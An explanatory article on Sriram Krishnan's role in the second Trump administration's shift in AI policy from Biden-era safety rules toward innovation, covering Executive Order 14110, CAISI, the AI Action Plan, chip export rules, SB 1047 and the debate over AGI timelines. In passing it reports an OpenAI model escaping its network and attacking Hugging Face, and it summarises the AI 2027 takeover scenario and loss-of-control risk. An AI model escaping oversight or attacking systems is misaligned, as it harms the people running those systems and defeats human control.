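# Sriram Krishnan and the US government's turn from AI safety to innovation

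## What did the administration change in 2025, and what was Krishnan's part?

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor who served as Senior White House Policy Advisor on Artificial Intelligence from January 2025 to June 30, 2026. During that time, the second Trump administration dismantled much of President Joe Biden's AI policy. AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems through misuse or loss of human control, was central to that policy. In Washington, the phrase also became a label for Biden's approach as a whole. Trump's officials put innovation and American dominance first. Krishnan's documented part in the change varied. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's main AI order long before he hired Krishnan, but the administration's July 2025 AI strategy is partly Krishnan's work.

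Krishnan came to government from product management and venture capital. He worked on the Windows Azure cloud platform at Microsoft, an advertising network at Facebook and the home timeline at Twitter, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*. In 2021 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he opened the London office and invested in AI and cryptocurrency companies. He left the firm at the end of 2024. Trump announced his appointment on December 22, 2024, according to Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members* (2024). The post was in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and its duties were to support American leadership in AI and coordinate policy across the government.

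The investor David Sacks was senior to Krishnan on AI. Trump (2024) had named Sacks "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" on December 5, in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*, and given him the job of guiding AI policy. Krishnan worked alongside Sacks until Sacks left for an advisory council in early 2026. Dawn (2026) reported in *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* that Krishnan announced his own departure that June without giving a reason.

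### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of the instructions in the 36-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), are for federal agencies. The main duty on AI companies is in section 4.2, which directs the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

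The order defines such a model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model must also be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it is. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. AI safety researchers call the last of these loss of control, and later official lists of risks leave it out.

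Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected them against theft and sabotage. They had to report who held each model's weights, the trained parameters needed to copy it. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

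Until the Commerce Department set more detailed criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal networking. A cluster running at that capacity would reach the general threshold for models in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real training runs take longer because they fall short of the peak rate. The thresholds therefore covered companies training at very large scale, but not ordinary software firms or university groups.

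Developers had to report results, but Section 4.2 did not require them to get approval before releasing a model. A company that had filed its reports could release its model whenever it liked, even if the results were bad. Licensing, which would have barred release until the government agreed, would have been a much stricter policy.

The rest of the order ranged widely:

- **Privacy.** The White House budget office had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, and NIST had to write guidelines on a mathematical technique for protecting individuals in datasets.
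- **Discrimination.** The Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring systems, and the housing department had to do the same for tenant screening.
- **Workers.** The president's economic advisers owed him a report on AI and the labor market, and the Labor Department had to draw up best practices for employers.
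- **Government use.** Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and the budget office had to set minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Biden also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

The order also sought to encourage innovation, with measures to attract foreign AI talent, help small developers and promote competition in chips. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a final rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programs.

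### The revocation, and the order that replaced it

In December 2023, a year before he chose Krishnan, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party then promised repeal in its July 2024 platform, which called the order "dangerous" and a hindrance to innovation (Fortune, 2024). Krishnan was still a partner at Andreessen Horowitz at the time, and repeal was already party policy when he joined the administration.

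Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes 78 earlier presidential actions, and Executive Order 14110 is the fifty-ninth on the list. The opening section gives reasons to do with diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI. The order gives no argument against the reporting duty it ended.

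The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports on large training runs and safety tests, along with the remaining assignments to agencies. The next order dealt with rules and guidance that agencies had already issued, which stay in force until someone withdraws them.

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on January 23. The order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). It required three officials to review all agency actions taken under the Biden order and identify any that obstructed this policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and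 buy AI, and the same three officials had 180 days to produce an action plan. The order has no provisions on testing models or on the risks they might pose.

The review had a fairly clear expected result, though it did not remove everything at once. Eric Gastfriend, who directed the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as the revocation came. When the budget office replaced its memoranda on government use of AI in April 2025, it kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum safeguards for what it now called high-impact uses.

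The three officials in charge of the review were the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto (Sacks) and the national security adviser. Krishnan worked in the science adviser's office and alongside Sacks, so he was close to the review, but the order gave him no formal responsibility for it.

### Vance in Paris

Nineteen days later, on February 11, Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, in quotes published by Reuters, adding that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He noted that safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years before, referring to the 2023 British summit that began the series.

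The law firm Mintz, in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), counted four priorities in Vance's speech: American AI should be the world's standard, governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI systems should be free of ideological bias, and AI should be good for workers. He directed his remarks on regulation at his European hosts as much as his own voters, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) read the speech as an attack on European rules. Vance also said that AI "will never replace human beings", in a passage that the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reproduced, and accused industry leaders who feared otherwise of missing the point.

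The most widely repeated line of Vance's speech, which The Spectator put above its transcript, was that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Vance did warn of dangers, but only those from abroad. In a section transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that the administration would block such efforts "full stop". Misuse had been half of what AI safety meant under Biden, and Vance kept the part about hostile states but treated it as a matter of national security.

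The United States then refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. The speech and the refusal changed no American law, but they ended American support for an international process that was originally about safety.

Krishnan was part of the US delegation to Paris. His Milken Institute biography lists the trip among his diplomatic work and describes his role as advocating for the American AI stack, meaning US chips, models and applications sold together as one product. He also spoke with ambassadors during the trip. The delegation reportedly had no technical staff from the AI Safety Institute, the government's specialists in testing models, although testing had been a large part of the earlier summits. The speech was Vance's, and Krishnan's presence in the delegation does not show that he wrote it.

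### The AI Safety Institute loses a word

The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. It was a small body without regulatory powers. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, so its testing depended on the companies' consent.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that the center would keep commercial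 AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

Paulo Carvao (2025), commenting for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory, and it is. It is also an odd description of the old institute, which could not limit anybody because it published guidance and ran tests that companies had agreed to.

The task lists show what changed better than Lutnick's reasons do. The left column below combines Nextgov's account of the old office in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) with the tasks Biden's order gave NIST, the institute's parent agency. The right column comes from the Commerce statement.

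| | Until January 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Understand and define the risks of AI systems; offer guidance on reducing them | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI |
| Guidelines | Best practices for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, with the aim of consensus industry standards | Best practices for measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
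| Testing | Guidelines for developers' red-team tests; benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | No specific task for NIST in the order's section on safety guidelines | Evaluate adversaries' systems, including for backdoors and malign influence; track foreign adoption and competition |
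| Abroad | Promote common approaches to AI risk with allies (a general aim of the order) | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; secure US dominance of standards |

Testing survived almost intact. Agreements with companies remained voluntary, the center stayed inside NIST, and cyberattacks and biological weapons were still the leading examples of what it should look for. The administration dropped the broader idea of trustworthiness, and with it any explicit interest in whether a model might evade human control. Lutnick's list limits the evaluations to "demonstrable risks". Loss of control could in principle qualify, since the examples begin with "such as", but a risk that researchers mostly expect from future systems is hard to demonstrate in advance. The work on foreign AI and foreign regulation also made the center an advocate for American companies, a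 role that conflicts somewhat with testing their products.

Observers disagreed about how much this changed. Writing for Gastfriend's organization, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In a second comment, from July, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. The task lists suggest that both were partly right, because the testing continued but its purpose changed.

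The Commerce statement does not mention Krishnan, though it lists the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he worked, among several bodies with which the center would coordinate its evaluations. The complaint about censorship and regulation is Lutnick's and does not show what Krishnan thought of the institute.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump had ordered in January came out on July 23, 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. Krishnan's part in it is well attested. *Sriram Krishnan Leaves White House AI Role* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that he listed "architecting and publishing" the plan among his achievements when he announced his departure, and that Sacks replied that Krishnan had co-authored it. The Milken Institute biography calls him a "key architect". These accounts come from Krishnan himself, a friendly colleague and a speaker page, though nobody seems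 to dispute them. The plan's introduction carries the names of Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who by then held the three posts that the January order had made responsible for it. Krishnan's credit is for the plan as a whole, so it doesn't support attributing any particular passage to him.

Most of the plan concerns growth. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It proposes to cut regulation, speed up the building of data centers, encourage open-weight models (which anyone can download, run and modify) and export the American AI stack to allies. It also continues to remove Biden-era themes. NIST was to strike references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk, and agencies were to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias".

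The plan, however, goes further on evaluation than the speech in Paris would suggest. It acknowledges that frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, may soon create new national security risks, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gives CAISI the lead in evaluating the models for those risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in these weapons, and recommends that the government recruit leading AI researchers for the work. Other recommendations cover testing facilities, guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI themselves, and regular meetings at which agencies can compare methods. To make biological weapons harder to build, the plan proposes that federally funded institutions order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

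America's AI Action Plan also recommends government investment in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, all of which are subjects that AI safety researchers study. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and describes this as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other fields where lives are at stake. Much of this research would have been classed as safety under Biden, but the plan presents it as innovation, on the argument that people will not rely on systems they cannot predict.

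The plan did not restore the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which had required companies above the computing threshold to tell the government about their training runs and test results. The government kept its testers and a good part of their research agenda, but under the plan it would learn about a model's dangers by testing it with the developer's cooperation, or from whatever the developer chose to share.

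Krishnan also claimed some credit for one later measure, the National AI Policy Framework order of December 2025. By then little federal regulation of AI models was left to remove, and the order targeted state AI laws, which the administration wanted to replace with a single, lighter national standard.

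## Why did Krishnan think the Biden approach to AI was wrong?

Krishnan believed that the United States was in a close race with China and that Biden's officials had made it harder to win. He accused them of focusing on existential risk (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) while keeping American technology from countries that wanted to buy it. He made this argument most fully in *Inside White House AI Policy*, an interview recorded for the podcast *Law, disrupted* on July 28, 2026, four weeks after he left government. The host, John Quinn, agreed with most of what Krishnan said. Quinn is a lawyer whose firm represents Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former employer.

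### The race and how to win it

By Krishnan's account, his work on the AI race with China began a few hours before he took office. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that performed well, apparently at low cost, and he entered the White House on a guest pass to brief officials on it. He said on the podcast *Law, disrupted* that from then on, the administration's whole worldview was about how to stay ahead of China.

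Krishnan's description of the American lead has changed. At a Politico event on September 16, 2025, he said the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" if the country built enough, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). By July 2026 he was calling the lead small, because Chinese developers of open-weight models had come very close to the frontier. The later description supports his argument better, since a country with an insurmountable lead could accept some regulation without losing its lead.

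Krishnan measured the AI race with China by adoption. "The metric is market share," he said on stage the day after the Politico event. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* explained that he meant the share of the world using the American AI stack. He considered this a matter of national security as well as economic dominance.

If the winner is whoever supplies the rest of the world, the US loses some ground each time Washington blocks a sale to a friendly country. It loses more when the buyer turns to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Krishnan's example of the right approach was the administration's agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which Broadband Breakfast described as a commitment by regional partners to build US-aligned data centers and buy American chips.

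Krishnan believes American companies do best when the government leaves them alone. He told Quinn that the way to win was to "let Silicon Valley cook", a phrase he credited to Sacks. In September 2025 he compared AI to the internet in the 1990s and warned that heavy-handed rules could stifle AI. He still saw some role for the government, including testing standards and keeping sensitive equipment away from adversaries.

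Krishnan acknowledged that AI carries risks, but told Law, disrupted that the best way to handle them was "through more technology, more innovation". This makes good sense for cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them, so the country with the best models can have the best defenses, provided its defenders get the models first. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen doesn't give hospitals a vaccine in time.

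### Was Biden's policy only about existential risk?

Krishnan said in the July interview that the Biden administration had "purely focused on existential risks". This misdescribes Executive Order 14110, which also dealt with privacy, discrimination, workers and the government's own use of AI. Krishnan's own AI Action Plan is further evidence against the claim, because none of the Biden-era themes it directed NIST to drop is an existential risk.

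Krishnan's charge would have been stronger if he had limited it to the order's reporting duty, which did cover loss of control. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, traced such rules to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to wealthy donors who shared Bostrom's fears. He was speaking in August 2024 on *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an episode of the podcast that Krishnan hosted with Aarthi Ramamurthy. But in the same conversation Casado said that the federal government had "really softened their stance" since the order. If he was right, by the end of Biden's term the policy was moving away from the position that Krishnan later attributed to it.

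### Did the revoked order keep American technology from allies?

Krishnan also said on *Law, disrupted* that Trump, in his first weeks, had rescinded an executive order that made it very hard for allies to get American technology. The order, Executive Order 14110, did not do that. The closest it came was instructing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models, but the companies could still serve those customers.

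Krishnan's description fits the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that the Commerce Department announced on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The department mainly wanted to stop China from getting advanced chips through other countries and to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and its close allies. The rule divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
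|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia | No national cap |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | National cap, with exemptions for small orders and larger allowances for approved data-center operators |
| Countries under US arms embargoes | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Almost none |

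The basic cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power in US export rules, for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models, rates 15,824 units, so the cap allowed about 50,000 of them. In September 2025 Krishnan mentioned that Elon Musk planned to run a million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by early 2026, so one American company expected to have at least twenty times the basic allowance of a whole country.

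Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, so the national caps never took effect. Krishnan seems to have conflated two Biden policies that Trump ended four months apart. His objection to the export rule is serious, but it is not a reason to abolish the safety reports in Executive Order 14110.

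Krishnan's best evidence is a story about the Paris summit of February 2025. He said on the podcast *Law, disrupted* that after Vance's speech he spent the day with ambassadors who were angry that America would not sell them "something that a teenager in America can get access to". The dates fit the Diffusion Rule, which was then a month old. Two members of the European Commission had also objected publicly, on the day the rule was announced, that it restricted chip exports to some EU countries and not others.

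The story is limited as evidence because Krishnan did not name the ambassadors or say how many there were. Some may have had older rules in mind, because Washington had required licenses for advanced chips going to much of the Middle East since 2023. The line about the teenager is an exaggeration, since the Diffusion Rule let a buyer in the middle group order the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year outside the cap. Krishnan also counted the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, among the allies whose access Trump had secured, but none of those countries had been under a cap.

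The ambassadors' anger shows that the rule hurt US diplomacy, but not that the countries it limited would have bought from China, which had few AI chips to sell in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Krishnan's argument is stronger over a longer period, because governments that doubt American supply have a reason to look for alternatives before they need them.

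### California, Europe and the cost of other people's rules

Before he joined the government, Krishnan opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models. In July 2026 he told *Law, disrupted* that the bill had "essentially tried to ban open source across the country". He said it would have made open models illegal in effect, because chief executives would have faced personal criminal liability for what happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

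The final text does not support this. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Their developers had to publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. If a developer broke the rules and caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million.

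The bill created no criminal liability for chief executives. Krishnan may have been remembering earlier drafts, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury until legislators removed the provision in August 2024. Even under those drafts, the crime would have been lying to the state, not releasing an open model.

The bill posed a real problem for open-weight models, though a smaller one than a ban. Developers would have had to take reasonable care over modified versions of their models as well as the originals. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, so a company might well have decided that releasing a very capable one was too risky. But the duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies under the developer's control, and a company that spent at least $10 million adapting someone else's model, using enough computing power, would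 have taken over responsibility for the result.

Casado made this more modest argument in the August 2024 episode. He said that ambiguity about liability would make large companies less likely to release open models, which startups and academics depend on, and suggested that Meta might already hold its models back. The bill would not have covered Meta's largest open model of the time, Llama 3.1, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the bill's threshold. But it could plausibly have discouraged Meta from releasing later models.

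Other critics saw some merit in the bill. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on the AI Action Plan at the White House, said on the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry in general.

More broadly, Krishnan objected that one large jurisdiction can set the rules for everybody. "We don't want California to set the rules for AI," he said at the Politico event. He used the same reasoning to defend Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, telling *Law, disrupted* that it would spare startups from hiring lawyers to launch a product under fifty sets of rules. The national law meant to replace the state laws would protect what he called the four Cs (creators, communities, children and freedom from censorship), none of which covers the catastrophic harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

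Krishnan used Europe as his example of what happens when regulators win. He joked about the cookie banners that Europe's privacy law has spread across the internet, and said that on a trip there after leaving office he couldn't use Meta's Muse Spark model because Meta had found a European launch too complicated. Casado had gone further in 2024, arguing that the privacy law helped the large social networks by making it harder for startups to compete with them. His argument has some force, since a large company can spread its legal costs over many more customers. But this doesn't mean every rule favors large companies, and SB 1047's cost threshold exempted most small developers.

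Krishnan was equally suspicious of proposals for an international AI regulator, which he thought would hand America's lead to distant bureaucrats. European leaders reject this description of themselves. DW reported that French President Emmanuel Macron said at the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi that Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation" and was a safe space for innovation and investment.

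### Why he wanted American open-weight models

Krishnan was most worried about the race in open-weight models. On the podcast Law, disrupted, he said that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 were very good, and that American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma were close but probably not ahead. Many companies want to control a model, adapt it to their own work or avoid the price of a frontier system. If the best model they can download is Chinese, they will build on it.

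He also thought open-weight models were good for security, and cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. According to Krishnan, the leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself because the work looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, which worked well. He called the episode "a wonderful advertisement for open weight models", though he would have preferred the model to be American.

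The incident is good evidence that defenders need a model that won't refuse them in an emergency. But an attacker can download the same model and use it for attacks, and the developer cannot take it back. Closed-model companies could also solve much of the problem by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less often. Krishnan's other security argument, that people can inspect an open-weight model, is only partly true because interpretability is limited, as his own Action Plan acknowledged.

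The incident also bears on Krishnan's earlier dispute over SB 1047. In 2024 he tried to present the other side's case to Casado, using the example of a model that breaks out of its test environment and does harm on the internet. Casado replied that there was "no shred of evidence" that large models develop dangerous new abilities just from training on more data. Two years later Krishnan described a real escape, which he called perhaps one of the first, and drew a lesson from it about open-weight models.

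On open-weight models, Krishnan's dispute was more with California's legislators and some safety researchers than with Biden. In July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting these models for the time being and recommended that the government monitor their risks. The Diffusion Rule, which also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, exempted weights that a developer had already published.

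### What market share leaves out

Krishnan suggested measuring market share by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Axios noted that this is much harder than it sounds, particularly for Chinese systems. The count is least reliable for open-weight models, where Krishnan thought China was strongest, because companies can run them on their own computers without reporting their use.

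Even a perfect count of market share would not measure capability or safety. A country could supply most of the world with cheap, older models while a rival built a more capable one and kept it for its army. A serious flaw also affects more people when the model is popular. When Quinn asked whether America was really ahead, Krishnan pointed to the models that Quinn and his clients used and to the value of American AI companies. Those are signs of commercial success, and he offered no separate measure of capability.

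Chip sales to China are the hardest case for his theory. At the Axios event, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that selling American chips to China defeats the purpose because even older chips can improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Huawei and slow its progress. A day earlier, he had told the Politico audience that the chips on offer, including Nvidia's H20, were far less powerful than the best American ones and that China was not getting enough of them to matter.

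These replies are in tension. If the chips are good enough for Chinese companies to prefer them to Huawei's, they will also help those companies build better models. The policy works only if the harm to Huawei outweighs the help to Chinese AI developers, and Krishnan gave no estimate of either. Axios suggested that Beijing might have accepted his reasoning, because it had just told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. But if China will not buy the chips, allowing their sale cannot keep Huawei out of its home market. In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but still a generation behind Blackwell.

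The customers also object that American market share makes them dependent on a foreign country. At the Delhi summit Krishnan said that the United States wanted all its allies, including India, to use the American AI stack. Pawan Khera, an opposition politician, summed up the offer as "American AI infrastructure, Indian data" (NewsX, 2026). Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, told his followers that India must fight to keep its engineers at home (Business Today, 2026).

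Michael Kratsios, Krishnan's superior at the science office, responded to the worry about dependence at the same summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that no country can realistically build everything itself, and that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people. His answer is reasonable as long as the supplier is dependable. But the Diffusion Rule had shown that Washington could change the terms for most of the world in a single announcement, and a later administration could do so again.

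### His former firm's interest

Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, and the policies Krishnan defended are good for those investments. In the August 2024 episode, Casado said he was working with several private companies that would spend $100 million on a training run, enough to meet SB 1047's cost threshold. He admitted that this biased his view. Krishnan told listeners at the outset that he opposed the bill, and mentioned that some of the money going into large language models came from Andreessen Horowitz, where he and Casado worked.

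The firm was pleased with what followed. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) welcomed the move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and praised the Action Plan for putting scientific progress and open source at its center. Krishnan had by then been in government for seven months. Casado was his former partner and, in his own words, a friend.

None of this proves that Krishnan acted for the firm's benefit. He expressed the same opinions publicly before he had any government power, and people who believe that regulation harms startups are likely to become venture capitalists. Whether his arguments about chips and open-weight models are right doesn't depend on who profits from them. His interest matters more when listeners have to take his word for the facts, as Quinn did when Krishnan told him that SB 1047 would have made chief executives criminally liable.

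## Was he right that imminent AGI had been "proven wrong"?

In late August 2025, Krishnan wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He had good reason to doubt that AGI would arrive within months, but his evidence could not rule out its arrival in the following years.

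The date matters because preparing for very powerful AI takes money and effort now, and the government gets little in return if such AI is decades away. Krishnan's argument for winning the race with China through market share also depends on the date. In *AI #131 Part 2*, an August 29, 2025 post on his AI blog, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the market-share case assumes AGI will not arrive while today's chips are still useful. If it might, which country owns the chips matters more than which company made them, and selling them to China becomes much riskier.

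According to an article in Lawfare, researchers have time to develop new safety techniques and governments have time to build trust if AGI is ten years away, but not if it is three. On the shorter timeline, national security officials could justify drastic steps such as nationalizing AI companies. Officials who wrongly expect AGI soon could therefore do real damage too.

### The post and the disappointment over GPT-5

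Krishnan wrote his post about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Expectations had been high because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Goldman (2025) described GPT-5 as a set of incremental improvements in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, and found that prominent people had stopped talking about AGI. Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would come within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

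David Sacks responded to GPT-5 before Krishnan did. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covered his post on X on August 11. According to *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Sacks wrote that the leading models were converging on similar performance and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". The article said that progress was still rapid and warned that talk of a slowdown could make preparation seem less urgent.

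Later that month Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, said most people in the administration thought runaway AI self-improvement was unlikely. Krishnan then published a post calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful" and effectively disproved. Transformer's *AI’s child safety failures are becoming unignorable* quoted the post in its issue before Labor Day 2025.

Many people outside the government shared his doubts. Salvaggio's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) had asked in March why policymakers acted as if AGI were imminent. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praised the AI Action Plan for leaving the term out, on the grounds that nobody had defined it clearly.

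### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, answered Krishnan on September 9. He accepted that the post was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had in development. But he thought that for policy the word should mean years rather than decades, and that GPT-5 had not disproved imminent AGI in that sense. He complained that Krishnan, who had promised to write about the subject separately, had so far given GPT-5 as his only reason.

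Mowshowitz's first argument was that GPT-5 was not as weak as it looked. It improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI noted that companies had released many more models in between this time, so users saw several small steps instead of one big one. Krishnan's evidence also depended on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. Prinz, a commentator on X, pointed out that the company could have given the name to o3 four months earlier, or saved it for the experimental model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

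GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger models would keep getting better. OpenAI had designed it to be cheap enough to serve to a huge number of users, and Mowshowitz argued that it was clearly smaller than the earlier GPT-4.5. A disappointing result from such a model is weak evidence of what a much larger one could do, and even weaker evidence of what other companies might build or what new methods researchers might find.

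Mowshowitz also argued that most people who took AGI seriously had not predicted it for 2025, so its absence that year could not refute them. He compared Krishnan's reasoning to hearing a warning in 1906 about the growing risk of a great-power war and declaring it false in 1911. A weak release should still lower the odds of early AGI somewhat, and he cited two forecasters who had adjusted. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought full automation by the start of 2028 now looked harder but had barely changed his estimate for 2033. Daniel Kokotajlo, the main author of the well-known forecast AI 2027, had moved his median date for AGI to 2029.

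Someone can deny that AGI is imminent and still think it may arrive within 15 years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known skeptics about current AI, had written that anyone who thought AGI was imminent was wrong. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked him about someone who expected it in 4 to 15 years, Marcus replied that he could probably agree on 8 to 15. Mowshowitz found that alarmingly soon for what he considered the most important event in history, and thought it called for an aggressive policy response. Mowshowitz's own rough guess was 2031.

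Krishnan's supporters could fairly answer that he had never said AGI was decades away. Mowshowitz inferred that view from the administration's policy, which made little provision for anything sooner. Some people in the industry had also made very bold forecasts, the boldest of which would have been a poor basis for government planning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on August 31 that "powerful AI" was still on course to be buildable by the end of 2026, and Mowshowitz did not believe him. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted in March that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz estimated the figure at about 40 percent.

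### The postponement of AI 2027

Krishnan's best support came from the forecasters themselves. AI 2027, which Vance had mentioned publicly, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China race to build ever more capable AI, until it escapes human control and takes over. In an interview with Rodriguez, recorded the same day as Mowshowitz's reply, Kokotajlo still argued AGI could arrive by 2029. He later pushed his forecast back again, and came to think AGI would probably not arrive before 2030.

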